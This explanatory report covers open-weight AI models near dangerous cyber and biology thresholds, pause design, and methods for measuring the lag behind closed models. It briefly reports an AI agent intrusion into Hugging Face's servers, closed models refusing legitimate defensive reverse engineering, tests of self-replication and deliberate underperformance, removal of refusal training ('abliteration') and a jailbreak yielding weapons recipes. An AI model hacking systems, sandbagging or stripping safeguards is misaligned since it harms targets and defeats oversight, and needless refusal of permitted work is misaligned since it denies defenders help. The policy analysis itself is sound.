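# Open-Weight Models Near a Dangerous Capability Threshold, and What a Pause on Closed Developers Can Achieve

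## What a triggered pause is, and why released weights cannot be called back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it controls. Models of either kind may become able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Some developers and governments therefore set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator must act. One possible response is a pause on training, release, or both. A triggered pause begins when someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and it applies to more than one developer.

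The difficult case is one in which a closed laboratory reports that its newest model has crossed a threshold, and a rule or agreement is about to stop its closed rivals as well, but a model that anyone can download scores almost as high on the same tests. The downloadable model's developer may be outside the agreement, perhaps in another country, and copies are already on machines that no regulator can inspect. The pause's administrators must decide whether stopping the closed developers still protects anyone, what to ask of companies that are about to publish more weights, and whether any measure can reach the existing copies.

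### What comes with a download

Training a model means adjusting a set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts them in the billions; the largest models now have trillions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report, and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is still far too much for a home computer. But the full file fits on one large hard disk, and anyone with the money to rent servers can run the model. Over time, the same ability also requires less hardware. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate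 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

The term "open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without a full record of how a model was made, outsiders who want to know whether hazardous material went into it must test the model or rely on what its developer says.

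Licences and usage policies bind companies that worry about lawsuits, but they don't technically prevent anyone from using a model to commit a crime. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot lets people use, modify, fine-tune (that is, train further) and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but that a company must sign a separate agreement if it sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon attaches an acceptable-use policy to Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model.

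### What a developer gives up on release

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes the powers a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these powers, because people can strip out the safeguards, share copies, and run them on private systems.

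Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to CBS News, Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. Anthropic also gives some users more access than others. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Nobody can limit access in this way with a downloadable file, because anyone who has the file has every ability in it.

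Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, carries over when a model's weights are released, but it is a weak safeguard. The French company Mistral, which published the weights of its Large 4 model around the start of November, warned that the protective barriers on its own servers do not carry over when customers host the model themselves, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral claims an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three tests of harmful prompts, the best among open models by its own figures. But AISI finds that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The usual method is called abliteration, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News. The 96.6% rate therefore applies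 to the model as released and is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker's version would refuse.

Closed models have vulnerabilities too. AISI found some in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce weapons recipes after a week's work, but it did this by manipulating the model's instructions, which requires no access to weights, so the result is only weak evidence against openness itself. But a closed developer that learns of a vulnerability can patch the one copy everybody uses. Had Moonshot patched Kimi 2.6 after Mindgard's warning, the patch would have reached only Moonshot's own service and whoever chose to download the new version.

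Closed and open-weight models differ most in how they can be withdrawn. TecAdmin lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, and when Anthropic retires it, the model will stop working for every customer at once. There is no date on which an open-weight model stops working for everyone. Outsiders have also built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's autumn report. A maker that deletes its own page therefore withdraws very little.

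An open-weight developer can limit misuse mainly before it publishes the weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and the released version solves 81% of the problems on one of the company's internal hacking tests, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, Metro Libre reports. The reduction is modest, and Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. But the company could not have done even this much after it published the weights on 4 November.

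### Thresholds for misuse and for loss of control

A misuse threshold concerns a model's help to people who intend harm. In cybersecurity, a developer might set the threshold at a model that can attack a company's network from first entry to final objective without human guidance. AISI tests this ability with "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to reach the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. The simulation has no active defenders, so finishing it does not show that a model would succeed against a well-guarded target. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide whether success on an undefended network is enough to cross it.

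In biology the line might lie at the point where a model gives people without scientific training a large advantage in dangerous laboratory work, which can be tested by comparing people with and without the model. When AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol is still some way short of producing a virus. But novices used to be held back by not knowing how to write one, and a regulator could reasonably base a threshold on a result like this.

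A loss-of-control threshold concerns the system's own conduct, or its power to speed up AI research. AISI tests for abilities a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself to other computers and deliberately underperforming in tests. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had then seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or underperform unprompted. That finding is a year old. Since then, according to CBS News, OpenAI's own agents have hacked into Hugging Face's servers. No misuse threshold would cover that incident, because no outside criminal was directing the agents.

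The distinction matters for a pause. If the danger is a person with bad intentions, that person can use a downloadable model when the closed one is unavailable, so an open model of nearly equal capability directly makes the pause less effective. If the danger is a very capable system acting on its own inside the laboratory that built it, pausing that laboratory is just as worthwhile when a somewhat weaker open model is running elsewhere. Open models may pose the same kind of danger later, once they reach the same level of capability.

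### Pausing training, and pausing release or access

A pause on training stops closed developers from building stronger models but lets them keep selling the ones they have. A pause on release or access lets training continue in private but keeps the new model, or existing ones, from the public. A training pause addresses loss of control more directly, since a system that misbehaves during development can do damage before it is released. A pause on release or access is better suited to preventing misuse. The two also affect open-weight developers outside the agreement differently.

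Under a training pause, closed developers stop advancing while others continue, so the others can close a lag that is already a matter of months in cyber ability. They can also keep learning from the closed models still on sale through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, distillation is widely thought to explain much of the progress of Chinese laboratories, though several of them deny it. A pause that also shut off access to closed models would remove this source of help, and if the denials are false, it might slow the open developers considerably.

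A training pause that covered only new models trained from scratch would miss much of the recent progress. In its announcement on the Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as its earlier model K3 with much more post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. Mistral credits the gains in Large 4 to three extra weeks of post-training on a preview version. Anyone with enough computing power can post-train published weights, so an open model can keep improving after its maker has stopped.

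During an access pause, customers who lose a closed model will look for another. A small precedent is the United States' temporary restriction on distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, which the same Russian account of Mistral's release links to increased demand for European AI. A pause could also hurt defenders. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the pause locks them out along with everyone else, much of that time is wasted. An exemption for verified defenders, modelled on Mythos 5.2, would avoid this, but some users would then keep access during the pause.

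### What open weights are good for

Any measure against open-weight models also has to account for the benefits it would remove. A hospital or a bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to the maker. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no provider can change or retire it, which is also why it cannot be recalled. Customers told Amazon (2026) that open weights put them in control of their AI. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. Some safety research, including work at AISI, needs the weights themselves. Competition also lowers prices, for attackers as well as other users. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

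The contested benefit of open weights is defence. After the attack on Hugging Face, advanced closed models refused to help the company with reverse engineering because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so it used open-weight models in the investigation instead. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite at least as likely. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories, though a closed developer could have met the same need by exempting the investigators from its safeguards.

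### The models in question, and the order of work

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight models come from China, the United States and France. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads most published comparisons of these models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release on 5 November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Mistral Large 4 is the main European model, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. A regulator would also have to watch DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series.

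Whether any of them is "close behind" depends on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical computing tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7 and Astra at 100. A regulator who looked only at Terminal-Bench would think the open model had already caught up.

The first step is to measure how far open models trail in the ability that triggered the pause. If the lag is short, the next step is to test the leading open model directly, with enough effort to find out what it can do after modification. The regulator can then judge marginal risk, the risk that the closed model adds to what people can already do with available tools, and use that to estimate what a pause on closed developers would achieve and for how long. The regulator decides whether to hold back further open releases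 after this, because the answer depends on how much time there is to protect. What to do about copies already released is decided last, although some measures, such as warning defenders, should start on the day of the finding.

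## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, a tester gives open and closed models the same tasks and scores them in the same way. The lag on date d is d − t, where t is the release date of the first closed model to score at least as high as the best open-weight model available on d.

Published estimates for 2026 of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two months to about eight, in large part because testers choose different tasks, rules for what counts as a match, and measurement dates.

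### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In the table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.00, which is too low to count as a match. The first closed model to score above K2.6 is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it trailed by about five months.

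That figure is the lag on the day the open model was released. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended, the lag had grown to 191 days, the age of the same closed model by then. A study that measures the lag on the day an open model comes out will therefore find a shorter lag than a study that averages over every day in a period.

Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5, so a strict count puts it at least eight months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, the count would have started from Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been four and a half months. A tenth of a point is far smaller than the margin of error on GLM-5.1's score, which runs from 147.55 to 157.07.

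To check whether a difference between models could be noise, Epoch redraws its set of benchmark scores at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. Under this lenient rule, K2.6 might well count as level with GPT-5.2, which scored 153.72. Its lag on release would then shrink to about two and a half months, the time since stronger closed models arrived on 5 February. The rule also makes it easier for models with fewer test results to count as caught up, because their margins of error are wider.

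### Epoch's general index and its cyber index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones on the general index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3). The average difference in score was 7 points (interval: 0 to 14). The intervals are wide because the gap varied greatly over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

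Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11) from January to May 2026. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright. Epoch describes the new gap as slightly larger than the old one, but it calculated the two differently. The October analysis averaged the distance between the open and closed curves across score levels, while the May analysis averaged it across days. Because the methods differ and four months falls inside October's interval, these two estimates alone are poor evidence that open models were falling further behind.

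The cyber lag looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 in October 2026 matched the closed frontier (the best closed score at a given time) of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct an exploit, a working attack on a software weakness. The index is less useful to a regulator whose threshold concerns another part of an attack, such as moving through a company's network without help.

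The lag varies from one ability to another. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind.

### The AI Security Institute's study of July 2026

The AI Security Institute measured the cyber lag with its own tests instead of collecting published scores. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open model in cyber when it was released, and compared them with closed models on two kinds of task.

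Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability, reverse engineering a program, or breaking weak cryptography. AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 to compare the results with older ones. Of the 70, 18 require a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts at a task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. When AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model matched the same closed models as before, which suggests the result doesn't depend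 on a tight token limit.

The other kind of task is "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it failed to keep track of a long plan.

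Together these results give AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month gap. Its internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown six to ten months, so the gap narrowed. Both figures come from AISI's own tests, which makes them better evidence of a trend than Epoch's two general estimates. But the comparison stops with GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the next contender performed significantly below the most recent closed models.

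AISI also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, but an attacker with a fixed amount of money could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. A lag measured at equal tokens therefore probably overstates the lag at equal spending. The lower price doesn't eliminate the gap in ability, though, because repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

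### Public benchmarks and private ones

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of a model whose lag differs greatly between benchmark suites. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, evaluated it in April 2026. CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

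CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. The list covers cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and two of the benchmarks use tasks that have never been public. CAISI combined the results with a method used in school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the abilities that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally, and put them on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

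The difference may arise partly because DeepSeek trained its model towards the public tests. Epoch AI says in its May analysis that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and thinks it plausible that their developers tune harder for the public ones. In CAISI's software results, the gap was wider on the private test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

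But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as V4 Pro. Unless OpenAI had tuned its small model in the same way, the drop must come partly from the tests. PortBench seems to separate strong models from middling ones much better than SWE-Bench Verified does. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks also matters. CAISI's cyber benchmark is public, V4 Pro did badly on it, and DeepSeek's report didn't feature it. So the six-month difference between the two lag estimates could come from at least three sources (tuning, benchmark selection and easy tests), and CAISI's data aren't enough to tell these apart. In each case, the developer's figure understates the lag.

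CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found something similar. It placed the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker there than even Opus 4.6. On cyber, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which AISI had also matched it with on the narrow tasks. The two government institutes used largely separate tests and both found a four-month lag, which is probably the firmest estimate published for an open model.

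The measured gap between open and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that this beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's fifteen or so benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind closed models.

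The table compares these estimates, along with one from December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counted the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

| Source and date | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | Best open model at each score | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
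| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | Best open model on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule; 8 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including two non-public tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
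| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, 32 steps | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Almost 7 months; more than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General suite; cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, about fifteen benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier closed-model scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

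### Which way each error runs

Some errors make open models look further behind than they are. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates them, because it made no special effort to find the prompts, tools and settings that would get the most out of each one. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place and did not test versions with it removed. That probably made little difference in cyber, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. An attacker with a single target and a few weeks to work on it might get more out of these models than either institute did.

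Poor hosting can also lower open models' scores. A closed developer runs its own model, presumably well, but a tester has to set up an open one. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version, with eight bits per number instead of sixteen, because that seems to be what Z.ai serves to customers. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Without the prompt that Z.ai recommended, GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10%. A tester who skipped these checks could easily overstate the lag by a month or two without noticing.

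Other errors, such as tuning to public tests and benchmark saturation, make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, ahead of Opus 4.6 on all of them, but a test can't show which model is stronger when all of them score near the top. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that a single set shouldn't be used to measure all models past and present. An old benchmark will eventually make the lag look like zero. Adding harder tests avoids this, but then part of any change in the measured lag comes from the change of tests.

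Closed developers also withhold some models for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, so its lag measures how far open models trail the best model that outsiders have tested. They may trail the best model inside a laboratory by more. This matters for a triggered pause, because the finding that triggers it may well concern a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used.

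Estimates of the gap disagree most because of sudden jumps and the choice between measuring in time and measuring in score. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. When a closed model jumps ahead, the score gap widens immediately, but the lag in months doesn't change that day because the best open model still matches the same older closed model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known weakness into a working attack, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. A regulator told only that GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" on cyber would not know that a closed model had already scored more than twice as high.

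AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months describes how fast open models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, and doesn't predict whether they will match the jumps that followed. Using the lag as a forecast means assuming that the next advances will be no harder to match than the last ones.

Dividing a score gap by the frontier's rate of improvement converts it into time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap of early 2026 equals about seven months, which is closer to the six months given by Epoch's strict rule than to the four given by its lenient one. When the two methods disagree this much, the regulator should report both, and should give more weight to the score gap if the closed frontier has just jumped.

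### Whether the gap is closing

Anyone planning a pause would want to forecast the lag a year ahead, but the forecast can depend on which measure is used. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted how far open models had trailed since 2024 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used general ranking. The gap had been shrinking steadily, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection and repeated the exercise on the 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis provides. The average gap across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

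On 3 December, Raschka put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index itself and K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, in ways that counted somewhat against Chinese models, which may explain part of the forecast's failure. The failure still suggests that extrapolating the lag in a straight line is of very little use.

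Sources also disagree on whether the gap is now growing or shrinking. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's later estimate for cyber is at the top of AISI's range, but it used different tests and a different model. Tom's Hardware suggests that the general gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to chips and closed developers get better at stopping others from training on their outputs. The nine-month figure is a projection, and the article starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months. A planner could reasonably use four to seven months as the working range for cyber and recalculate it whenever a strong open or closed model comes out.

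### The lag and the distance to a threshold

Even with a good figure for the lag, a regulator can't work out when an open model will cross the threshold without knowing where the threshold is. If the threshold corresponds to a score T, the best open model scores O, and open models gain r points a year, then the time left is (T − O) / r, which doesn't include the closed frontier's score.

The same five-month lag can leave an open model past a danger threshold or almost a year short of it, depending on where the threshold is. K2.6, for example, scored 151.60 on the general index and was five months behind when it was released. The index doesn't measure danger, so this is only an illustration. If someone had set a threshold in 2025 at GPT-5's level, 150, K2.6 would have been over it on release, and the lag would have given no protection. If the threshold were at GPT-5.5's level, 158.22, K2.6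 would have been 6.6 points short, or nearly six months at 14 points a year. If it were at 165, K2.6 would have been almost a year away.

The cyber results show that an open model's lag behind the closed frontier can be a poor guide to how close it is to a dangerous threshold. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, yet Epoch found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. If a developer had set its threshold at that ability a year or two ago, an open model would now be across it. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, but it stalled about a third of the way through the simulated network. If the threshold had been completing all 32 steps unaided, GLM-5.2 would have been far from it, and four months would have been a bad estimate of how long an open model would take to get there.

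The lag has to be measured on the ability named in the threshold, because a lag on a general index is weak evidence of whether an open model can attack a network, and even a lag in exploit-building is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a whole attack. When the threshold has several parts, the regulator needs to know where the open model stands on each, since a model that has passed three parts out of four has not crossed the threshold, however small its average lag.

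Published lags measure the time between releases, but a closed developer may find that its model has crossed a threshold weeks or months before releasing it. If the developer makes that finding two months before release, and an open model matches the closed one five months after release, defenders have seven months from the finding, provided that someone tells them about it. A company may also offer an open model through its own service before it publishes the weights. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. For questions of control, the lag should be measured to the later date.

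### Biology

Almost all the evidence above concerns general or cyber abilities. For biological weapons, where a misuse threshold might matter most, neither AISI nor CAISI gives a lag in months in these studies, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though it answered a smaller share than other Chinese models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so the test measures the model's safeguards. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would score poorly on safety and still be of little use to a terrorist.

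Two science benchmarks come closest to measuring ability. On FrontierScience, which has hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, with a standard error of about three points on each. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the same subjects, the scores were 91.4% and 95.5%. Open models are close behind on these tests, and in CAISI's April evaluation V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, 74% to 72%. These results do not show that the lag in biology is zero, because both benchmarks mix three sciences, GPQA scores are already near the maximum, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can help a novice through laboratory work that keeps going wrong.

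AISI's experiment with viral recovery protocols, described earlier, comes much closer to measuring the danger. To measure the lag this way, AISI would have to add a group working with the best open model and repeat the comparison whenever a new one came out. Recruiting people for every release is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and the open model could be out of date by the time the results were in. A regulator that received a threshold finding in biology today would have no measurement of the lag and would have to start by testing the open models directly.

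## Testing whether a released model is already at the threshold

A developer determines that its closed model has crossed a threshold by running it on particular tasks with particular tools and limits. To learn whether an open-weight model has crossed it too, a regulator has to run that model on the same tasks in the same way. Published scores are a poor substitute, because a model can score differently when somebody else runs the test. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, in a joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 24%. The difference is small but larger than chance alone would usually produce, and the standard error doesn't account for other causes.

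### How to run the test

The regulator must first obtain the right tasks. If a closed developer reached its finding on internal tests, the regulator needs a copy of those tests or a government institute that can run equivalent tasks on both models.

Tasks also go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, and by August four publicly released closed models had done so. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A new finding about the cyberattack threshold would more likely be based on a network like Zero Energy than on "The Last Ones". AISI has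 so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so a regulator would have to test the leading open models on it.

To compare an open model with a closed one, the tester needs the closed model without its service-side filters, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the filters. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models without these filters. An open model that someone runs privately has no such filters, but it does have refusal training. CAISI left that training in place, which is reasonable for comparing models but not for deciding whether a model is at the threshold.

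How much refusals affect test results depends on the field. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. In biology, refusals can hide a model's ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, reports results on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while a version that OpenAI had trained further scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A regulator who tested only the released version would have recorded no ability on these questions.

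Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, includes the time and money testers allow it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A test that stopped after two hours would almost certainly have recorded a failure. The effect was smaller in Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, where the model solved 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, a limit a patient attacker would not have. AISI also thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the model could improve on its Zero Energy results.

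Someone also has to read the records of the successful runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a benchmark run by the security company Enclave, for $4.65 in total. Tsarimi reviewed the runs in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (2026) and found that six followed the route the company had planned and five did not. An unplanned route is still evidence of hacking ability if it uses a genuine weakness, though perhaps not of the skill the task was meant to test. It is much weaker evidence if it relies on a fault in the test network. In Zero Energy, for example, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

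The runs are cheap. GPT-6 Astra, the slower of the two models that solved Zero Energy, cost a median of $429 per solve, so ten runs would cost about $4,300. Hosting the open model can be harder. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the specifics of how it was hosted.

### What should count as comparable

Let T again be the threshold score, and let δ be the largest shortfall that would make no practical difference to an attacker. Suppose the open model's test score has a 95% confidence interval from L to U. If L is at least T − δ, the regulator can treat the model as at the threshold. If U is less than T − δ, the model as tested is below it. If T − δ falls between L and U, the test is inconclusive, and the regulator needs more runs or more tasks.

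The regulator should set T based on the description of the danger. The closed model's score is usually the wrong value for T, because that model may be well past the threshold.

A small number of runs leaves a very wide confidence interval. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would narrow it to between 5% and 18%. The regulator also has to choose δ before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the value that gives the answer it wants.

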